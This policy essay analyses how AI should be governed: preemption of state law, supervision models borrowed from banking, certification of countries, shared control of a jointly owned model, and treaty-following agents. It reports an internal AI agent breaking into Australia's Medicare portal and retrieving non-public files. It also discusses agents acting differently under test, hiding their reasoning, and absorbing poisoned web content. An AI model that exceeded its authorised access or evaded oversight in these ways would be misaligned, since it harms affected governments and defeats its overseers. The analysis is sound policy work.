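After the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's law, the state replaced it in May, before any ruling, with a milder one based on giving notice. EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. A doubtful claim of federal power can therefore change state law if the state would rather not pay to fight it.

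In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft AI bill that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). States could not have enforced any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model (The Daily Signal, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*), though they could still have regulated what happened after deployment. Lori Trahan's office (2026) said the bill would turn the leading state frontier laws, those of California, New York and Illinois, into federal law.

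On 16 June, 203 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the override (Axios, 2026, *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*). The version introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, was narrower. It would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but states could still legislate on matters such as child safety and privacy. A Senate draft in September would still have overridden state AI laws, in exchange for a legal duty of care on AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

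In November Trahan revised her bill to call for "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum and stronger state laws survive. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that by 4 December there were three major federal bills on frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws. They call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. None of the three has passed, and Obernolte has not signed on to Trahan's new version.

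The main argument for a full override is that companies need one set of rules. Jay Obernolte's office says a uniform standard would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations", and the trade association CCIA also wants a single rulebook (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Supporters could add that a developer will not train a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state in effect regulates the whole country, including people who cannot vote there. The federal government also has intelligence about foreign threats that California lacks.

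The legislators mainly object that an override would stop states from responding while AI is advancing quickly. The objection is strong if the federal rules are weak, because an override would then remove state protections without replacing them. Congress has yet to pass a frontier AI law, and if it passed one that barred stricter state rules, states could not correct its mistakes.

The three state laws on frontier AI mostly differ without conflicting, and they apply mainly to the largest developers, which can afford to file several reports. This weakens the argument that a patchwork of state laws burdens companies. That argument would be stronger if one state required something that another banned, but Congress could override state law in just those cases. A federal minimum would leave companies with some duplicate work, but it would let a state try a stricter rule before the whole country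 adopts it.

Under a federal minimum, somebody still has to decide which state laws are "more protective", as Broadband Breakfast points out. Suppose federal law requires a yearly audit and incident reports within 72 hours, while a state requires no audit but wants reports within 24 hours. The state law is weaker overall but stricter on reporting. If a court compares the laws as a whole, the state's deadline no longer applies, but if it compares them rule by rule, the company must have the audit and report within 24 hours. Comparing rule by rule protects people better and is easier to apply, so the federal statute should specify it.

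### Home and host supervisors

Bank supervisors from different countries have no common government above them, so they share the work by agreement. A bank's home supervisor is in the country where the bank has its headquarters, and its host supervisors are in the other countries where it does business. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which central banks set up in 1974 after the German bank Herstatt failed, writes the standards. They are not legally binding, and each member has to put them into its own law.

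Under the committee's first agreement, in 1975, the home supervisor was mainly responsible for checking that a bank's foreign branches were solvent, and the host supervisor for checking that they had enough cash to meet withdrawals. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International exposed a gap in this arrangement. Its holding company was in Luxembourg, its main operations were in London and much of its business was elsewhere, and no supervisor oversaw the whole group properly. Regulators closed it for fraud in July 1991. The committee responded in 1992 with minimum standards, under which a capable home authority must supervise the bank as a whole, and a host that thinks this is not happening can restrict the bank or refuse to let it in. Supervisors of large international banks also meet in groups called colleges to share information.

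The regulator in an AI company's home country could oversee training, security and models used inside the company, while regulators in host countries checked how its products affected their own residents. The company would not have to give its weights to thirty governments. But host countries would depend heavily on American and Chinese regulators, who may put their own companies' success first.

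Iceland's banking crisis shows how badly this can go for a host country. Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank, took deposits from about 300,000 people in Britain through online accounts called Icesave. The accounts belonged to a branch, so Iceland was the main supervisor. When the bank failed in October 2008, Iceland's deposit insurance could not cover the British savers, and Britain froze Landsbanki's assets under an anti-terrorism law. In 2013 a European court rejected the claim that Iceland's government had to make up the shortfall.

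The host country could remedy this by requiring a local subsidiary with its own capital. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve told large foreign banks to put their American subsidiaries under a separately capitalised US company. A country could similarly require an AI company to keep assets or insurance there to pay for damage. This would help with ordinary harm, but no amount of local capital could cover a catastrophe.

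### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would judge countries and leave companies to their national regulators. It would work in four steps:

1. States agree on minimum standards. One option is for every country to license companies that train models above 10²⁴ FLOP and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
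2. The organisation checks whether each country has put the standards into law and can enforce them.
3. Certified countries refuse to import goods that contain AI from uncertified ones, or that relied on such AI anywhere in their supply chain.
4. They also refuse to sell uncertified countries advanced chips and other things needed to build AI.

The proposal covers only civilian AI and requires a licence above its threshold, while the MIRI drafts ban training above the same figure. National regulators would deal with the companies, so foreign inspectors would see fewer trade secrets. A country without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies. Twenty governments in a dispute over one company would instead argue about whether its home country regulates properly.

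States could choose to make steps 3 and 4 a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading with an uncertified one would risk losing its own certification. Although each state would normally prefer to leave punishment to others, under this rule states could avoid imposing it only by acting together. But Trager and colleagues warn that if an important market left, others might follow and the arrangement could collapse.

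The UN aviation agency, ICAO, audits how well countries oversee their airlines, a separate task from judging disputes. Countries with large markets act on the results and on their own checks. The US Federal Aviation Administration downgraded Mexico's safety rating in May 2021 for failing to meet ICAO standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing US routes but could not add new ones until September 2023. The International Maritime Organization cannot enforce its shipping standards, but ports in other countries can detain or turn away ships registered in a country that fails to meet them.

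The third model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It publishes a grey list of countries under increased monitoring and a black list of the worst offenders. Banks treat customers from listed countries with more suspicion, so being listed can harm a country even without formal sanctions. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries passed laws against terrorist financing faster than comparable unlisted countries.

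The FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36% ten years earlier, but that many still got poor results. Similarly, an AI organisation could easily check that a country licenses large training runs, but would find it much harder to tell whether the country's regulator would notice an unlicensed one. Trager and colleagues want the organisation to measure results as well as laws, as the FATF tries to do.

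Poorer countries complain that they make up most of the lists. The United States received the lowest rating in 2016 for its rules on identifying companies' real owners, but the FATF did not list it. The task force suspended Russia's membership in 2023, yet repeatedly declined Ukraine's requests to blacklist Russia. In 2021 India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said that his government had ensured that Pakistan stayed on the grey list. These examples don't show that the listed countries met the standards, and the FATF has also listed richer countries such as Malta and the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 it announced new criteria that focus more on richer countries. But a government can easily use a rival's lobbying as an excuse to ignore its listing.

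The problem would be worse for AI, because the most dangerous systems come from the countries that are hardest to punish. Trager and colleagues note that the great powers broadly agree about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and keeping aircraft safe, while their interests in AI diverge. If the organisation refused to certify the United States, other countries would have to stop buying American AI and many products made with it, and few would do so. Certification could still be useful for the narrower task of stopping companies from moving to a small country with no rules.

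### OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, an incident that none of these four methods covered. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then retrieved both public and non-public files from the Medicare portal. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

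| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date, after reviewing past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security flaws | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, see the email | 84 |
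| 15 September | They confirm that the flaw exists | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have heard by now | 92 |

Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the UN and told Sam Altman he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. Three other government systems may also have been affected. OpenAI waited 29 days after recording the breach, then sent its warning to a general inbox. The Australian government was responsible for some of the delay, because Services Australia took another nine days to tell the prime minister's office.

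Australia had several legal options, but all were awkward. Its criminal law covers unauthorised access to computers in Australia even when the offender is abroad. But the prosecution would have to prove that a person or company meant to gain access and knew it was unauthorised, and OpenAI had asked for research, not unauthorised access. Australian privacy law requires the organisation that holds personal data, in this case Services Australia, to report a serious leak, but OpenAI said no personal data had leaked.

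Services Australia had already found a similar gap in its legal powers. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reported that, after large data thefts at two Australian companies in 2022, the agency's plans acknowledged that it "does not have legislated authority to compel third-parties to share information". The federal auditor recommended a power to make companies report breaches involving Medicare or welfare identifiers. Even that power might not have required a company to report an intruder that took no identifiers.

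Australia could instead sue in the United States, where foreign governments can bring cases and the federal computer crime law allows civil claims over losses of at least $5,000. The investigation could easily cost that much, but the question of intent would come up again. A claim against the US government would be weaker still, because a state is normally responsible for a private company's actions only if it directed them or failed in a duty to prevent the harm. Britain had accepted such a duty by treaty in the *Alabama* case, but no AI treaty contains one.

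Australia can probably put the most pressure on OpenAI through access to its market. OpenAI sells its services there, and the government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. The law could require any company selling AI in Australia to report break-ins by its agents, including agents it uses only internally. Ordinary product rules would not cover this case because OpenAI had not sold or released the agent.

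California's incident law would probably not have helped either. It covers death or injury caused by loss of control over a frontier model, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. A break-in that only exposes files would usually fall outside both categories. Any unauthorised entry into another government's system would be a better trigger for international notice, because a company can apply that test without first assessing the harm.

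Swedish workers detected radiation from Chernobyl two days after the explosion in 1986, before the Soviet Union had told anyone abroad. Within five months, governments had adopted a convention requiring a state to notify other countries at once of a nuclear accident that may affect them.

Suppose a similar AI agreement had given OpenAI 72 hours to tell the US government, which then had 24 hours to tell a named office in the Australian government. If OpenAI first knew on 12 August, Australia would have heard by 16 August, 25 days before the email and 34 days before the news reached the prime minister's office. Services Australia could have closed the hole a month earlier. But 58 days would already have passed since the break-in, because a duty to report doesn't make a company notice something sooner. That would require a separate duty to check agents' activity promptly, which could be a large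 task, since OpenAI's review covered billions of runs.

If the warning went through Washington, the US government would learn of a hole in another country's systems before that country did, and its intelligence agencies might prefer to use the hole rather than report it. Australia, a close ally, might accept that risk, but China would not. If the company had to notify the US government and the affected country at the same time, Washington would not learn of the hole first.

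## Joint control of one AI system: whose instructions it follows

If several governments jointly own or supervise one AI system, they may give it conflicting instructions. Suppose the United States tells a shared model to search a foreign bank's network for evidence of sanctions evasion, and Japan tells it not to. The model will either search the network or not, so one instruction prevails even if the governments never decide which should.

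AI companies handle conflicting instructions by ranking the people who give them. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, ranks the company's own rules first, then those of businesses that build on a model, then users' requests. Governments that regard each other as equals have no such ranking. They could write rules for a shared system in advance, vote when a conflict arises, or let the system interpret their agreement. Rules written in advance cannot cover every case, and a vote is too slow for a system that takes thousands of actions an hour. Letting the system interpret the agreement is fast, but the governments then depend on its interpretation.

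### Forethought's controls on a shared model

Forethought's plan for a jointly owned AGI developer combines advance rules and votes with physical controls. The nine founding countries would need a two-thirds majority to set limits on the "model spec", the document that sets out how the AI should behave. One such limit would prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person.

The ban on loyalty covers a model that secretly favours one government, but it does not specify what the model should do when the United States and Japan disagree. The founders could require the model to accept only instructions that carry the project's digital signature. They would still need a default for when they cannot agree on a new instruction. A deadlock would help whoever wanted the last authorised task if the model continues it, or whoever opposed that task if the model stops.

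The plan also includes two physical controls, mainly to guard against an American takeover of the project. The leaders of every founding country would have access to shut-off switches for the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

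Adi Shamir published a method for sharing a key in this way in 1979. The project would hide the key in a curve whose equation has six unknown numbers, and give each of the nine founders one point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and reveal the key, while five are consistent with every possible key. A harder problem is that chips normally need the decrypted weights to run the model, so whoever controls the building may be able to copy them.

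### A disagreement over deployment

Suppose the United States and five other founders want to deploy a new model, while Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand think it needs more safety tests. If the six also have two thirds of the votes, the decision to deploy passes.

| Provision | Fewest founders who can use it to stop deployment | What the three dissenters can do |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on deployment | One if it is the United States, otherwise four | Nothing, once they have lost |
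| Limits in the model spec | None, unless the limits already cover the case | Insist on any testing rule already there |
| Ban on loyalty | None | Object if the model favours a member of the majority |
| Encrypted weights | Four | Nothing, because the other six can decrypt them |
| Shut-off switches | One | Shut the model down |

If a fourth founder dissented, the four could both defeat the proposal and keep the weights encrypted. They would have less control over the weights if the project had already decrypted them for testing. Forethought does not specify whether each new use would need fresh agreement.

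The encryption rule also counts founders equally, although their voting power depends on how much they invest. Six American allies could therefore decrypt the model even if the United States objected. The United States could defeat a proposal to deploy it, but the allies could still physically run it in data centres on their own territory until the United States used its switch. American negotiators would probably demand that nobody could decrypt the weights without the American part of the key, which would give the United States a veto over decryption as well.

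The draft treaty text in Forethought's appendix mentions neither the switches nor the encryption. If negotiators adopted that text unchanged, the three dissenters would have no physical way to stop the model.

### Nine switches

New Zealand could use its switch to shut the model down, but it could not make the project run more tests or restrict the model to hospitals. It would have to bargain for those things by threatening a shutdown. Because each founder can veto the model's operation in this way, a two-thirds majority can start the model but can keep it running only while all nine governments tolerate it.

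A founder could threaten a shutdown in an unrelated dispute, as with the kill switches for chips that Scher and colleagues mention. The threat would grow stronger as countries relied more on the model to run power grids or defend networks.

Requiring two founders to act together would reduce this danger at a fairly small cost in safety. Suppose each of the nine founders has a 5% chance each year of using its switch without good reason, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

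1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 37%.

Suppose that the United States does seize the project, and that each of the other eight founders has a 50% chance of noticing and responding in time.

| Founders needed to shut the model down | Chance that enough misuse their switches in a year | Chance of stopping an American seizure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 7% | 96% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 86% |

The probabilities are invented, and real governments would not act independently. For example, American pressure might deter all eight allies at once. But the large drop in mistaken shutdowns is a good reason to prefer two switches to one. Alternatively, one founder could stop the model for three days, after which it would restart unless three others agreed to keep it off. Both arrangements assume that the switch still works after a seizure, but a government that controls a data centre may be able to disconnect the switch.

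### How Treaty-Following AI would work

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes that AI agents interpret the governing text themselves. The proposal builds on law-following AI, or agents designed "to refuse illegal orders and illegal means" (Institute for Law & AI, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, 2026). A treaty-following agent would generally obey the state that deployed it but refuse any action that violated a particular treaty. In the main version of the proposal, each state runs its own agents, which all follow the same text. A jointly owned model could follow its founding treaty in the same way.

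Before accepting a goal or taking an action, the agent would reason in writing through five steps:

1. It looks for possible treaty problems in the goal or in its plan for reaching it.
2. It finds the provision that it might breach and works through the plausible readings.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other sources that the treaty allows, such as rulings by an arbitral body, and ranks the readings.
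4. It estimates whether the chance of a breach is within an acceptable level of legal risk, which the treaty may define.
5. It refuses if the risk is too high, and otherwise carries on.

A full legal analysis before every action would be expensive. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents could save it for doubtful cases, or reuse other agents' reasoning from similar cases. A limit on the risk of each action would also allow many breaches. With a limit of 1%, an agent that took 1,000 actions at that level of risk would breach the treaty about ten times. When several agents divide up a task, each may correctly find its own part lawful even though the whole operation is unlawful.

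Treaty-following AI agents appeal to states mainly as a way to make believable promises with fewer intrusive inspections. An obedient agent with no legal limits might break a treaty to help its government, even if nobody had ordered it to. Other states could not tell whether it had acted on orders and would probably assume that it had. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders, leak them or worry about prosecution, but an AI agent may do none of these things. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which machine agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did. They also hope that treaty-following agents could make it very hard for a leading state to go back on a promise to share AI's benefits.

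Governments may hesitate to use an AI agent that reliably refuses to break a treaty, because it would also refuse in an emergency. A government could respond to a refusal by switching to a different agent, so other states can rely on its promise only to the extent that they can detect the switch.

### One clause, two readings

Suppose two states, A and B, agree that their AI agents will not "interfere with" each other's electricity grids. A thinks this forbids causing a blackout or altering data, but allows its agents to secretly enter the grid's network and map it. B thinks any unauthorised entry is interference. A then tells its agent to map B's network without changing anything.

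Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters must read a treaty's terms in good faith, giving them their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Both readings could pass this test. Maas and Olasunkanmi recognise that a neutral judge would look for the best reading, and a government's lawyer for a defensible one that suits the client. They doubt that a state would deploy an agent that ignored the state's interests in such cases, and suggest that the parties might tolerate small differences. But a difference over secret entry to a power grid is not small. If A's agent may choose any defensible reading that favours A, the treaty hardly restrains A more than A's own lawyers would.

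The two governments could avoid this by defining "interfere" in the treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi point out that agents can process very long texts, so states could write rules for individual military bases or undersea cables. For questions the text leaves open, they favour a human arbitral body that could also rule on hypothetical cases before any agent faced them. If the body ruled that mapping counted as interference, both states' agents would have to refuse to do it.

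A and B might instead settle the matter themselves after signing. The Vienna Convention requires interpreters to take into account any later agreement between the parties about a treaty's meaning, along with later practice that establishes such an agreement. The later agreement therefore carries great weight, but it does not automatically change how an agent behaves. Each state would have to retrain its agents or connect them to an up-to-date record of agreements. If B updated its agents a month before A did, the two states' agents would follow different rules during that month.

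Practice is riskier to rely on than a signed agreement. A's agents might map B's grid thousands of times without B noticing, which would not legally establish that B agreed. But the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, whom Maas and Olasunkanmi quote, warn that how a language model interprets the law may depend more on the volume of material than on its source. States could exploit this by flooding the internet with favourable claims. In 2025 a pro-Russian network called Pravda was publishing as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence chatbots. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated its false stories at least a third of the time. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest letting agents rely only on authenticated records. A shared register, in which an interpretation counts only once both governments have signed it, would provide such records and stop either government from changing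 the meaning alone.

B would still need to know that A's agents follow the same text. A could publish the treaty and its agents' instructions, but that would not prove what A actually runs. The methods in *Treaty-Following AI* include checking that a model's weights match an approved version, and having agents connect regularly to a certified server that compares some of their legal judgments with those of an independent system. If 1% of A's tasks used agents without the treaty limits, a random check of 300 tasks would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But the sample must be drawn from all of A's tasks, and A could keep some out of it by running unrestricted agents in a hidden data centre or through a supposedly private company. An agent might also behave differently when it detects a test.

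Even if both states were honest, an agent might also find a loophole by reasoning that treaties bind only states, so the treaty does not apply to it. Maas and Olasunkanmi recommend closing this loophole by naming the agents in the treaty and making each state responsible for what its agents do.

### Is a legal argument a safeguard?

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, reject the technical basis of the proposal. They argue that a language model predicts text and does not weigh legal risk as a judge would. If the same model writes the legal analysis and decides whether to act, the check is "merely advanced prompt engineering", because the model may produce an approval instead of the refusal it should have produced. They contrast this with hard access controls. An agent with no password for B's grid, running on a machine isolated from outside networks, cannot enter the grid, however persuasive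 its reasoning.

The criticism is strong where the forbidden act is easy to describe in advance. A state that promises to stay out of a network should block its agents' access as well as tell them not to enter. But access controls cannot be used to judge whether a cyber operation is proportionate, or whether a medical model has become general enough to fall under a training limit. They also don't solve B's problem, since A would set the permissions for its own agents and could change them.

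The argument about prediction is less convincing. B cares how often A's agents refuse when they should, not whether their reasoning resembles a judge's. Maas and Olasunkanmi make a similar point, and they present the written reasoning loop as one possible design and training the model to comply as another. They also concede much of the practical case against relying on today's systems. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and developers who penalise bad reasoning may teach it to hide that reasoning. Deeks and Hollis found that models could describe the correct method for identifying customary international law but did not apply it. In the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock trial in international law, AI-written arguments earned average to superior scores, but judges found their legal analysis weak.

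### Measuring how far interpreters disagree

Even a reliable agent needs a text that different readers will apply in the same way. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, developed a way to measure this. They took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models and asked five models from other companies whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. They measured disagreement by entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is

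H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

where p is the share of judges who say yes. It is 0 if all five agree, 0.72 if they split four to one and 0.97 if they split three to two.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, this happened in more than 85% of conversations. One of the two required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which resembles the aim in Forethought's proposal "to develop advanced AI for the benefit of all humanity". Wording that every government could readily agree to may therefore give a jointly owned system little guidance.

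He and his colleagues tested two remedies. The first was to tell all five models to interpret the rules using the same principle, chosen from twelve that lawyers use to interpret statutes, such as reading the words narrowly or following their purpose. This usually reduced disagreement on the five most contested rules, although for some rules only a few of the principles helped. The second was to have a model reword five rules. To test the new wording, they measured how much a single model's judgments of cases disagreed across the twelve principles. Changing "minimize overall threats to humanity" to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" cut this disagreement, measured as average entropy, from 0.413 to 0.033.

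Rewording can also change what a rule requires. One rule required the model to "discourage and oppose" torture, but its replacement only forbade the model to "promote or condone" it. Most of the seven human reviewers saw no substantial shift in the chosen revisions, but a diplomat might fairly say that this one removed a duty to speak out. He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency does not guarantee that a rule still does what its drafters intended. They tested everyday conversations, not treaties, with AI models as judges, so the figures do not measure how often governments would disagree.

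The problem persists in stronger models. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models judged 5,000 responses against OpenAI's Model Spec. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet rated 48.1% of them non-compliant, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and OpenAI's o3 35.5%. Most of the disagreements came from different readings of the text, not carelessness. If A and B bought their agents from different companies, the agents could disagree about a treaty even if neither government had tried to influence them.

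Writing a longer treaty could make matters worse. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six models rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, first one at a time and then all 57 together. The models were usually more lenient when they saw the whole set. All six became less likely to find a breach of the sort of rule joint owners would care about, one that bars a model from pursuing objectives other than those it was given.

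The models' verdict on the whole set of rules conflicted with their verdicts on the individual rules in roughly 10–30% of cases when there were two rules, and in 40–80% when there were 57. Part of this increase arises because more rules give more chances for error. If a model wrongly found a breach 2% of the time when it judged a single rule, it would make at least one such mistake across 57 independent judgments about 68% of the time. But that does not explain why the models applied the same rule more leniently when it was in a long list. None of the six models was among the strongest public ones, which may do better. Asking the models to consider every rule in turn helped three of them and made two worse. Training a model for consistency and rewriting the rules both worked better.

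Negotiators sometimes choose vague words so that everybody can sign. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in two large public discussions and found that vaguer statements did not win broader support. Vagueness may still help in treaty talks, because diplomats have more reason than members of the public to hide a disagreement.

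Dong and colleagues' method could at least show negotiators what they are postponing. Raters decide whether a rule permits each of a set of test cases, and the score for a case is 4x(1 − x), where x is the share who say it does. A and B could each supply cases and raters before signing their agreement on power grids. Secret mapping would score 1, the maximum, if the raters split evenly, and 0.36 if 90% said the treaty forbade it. Dong and colleagues also use AI models to simulate the raters, which is cheaper, but they have compared the results with human judgments only for university speech rules. A low score would not bind either government. A might accept B's reading in the test and return to its own once a map of B's grid became valuable.
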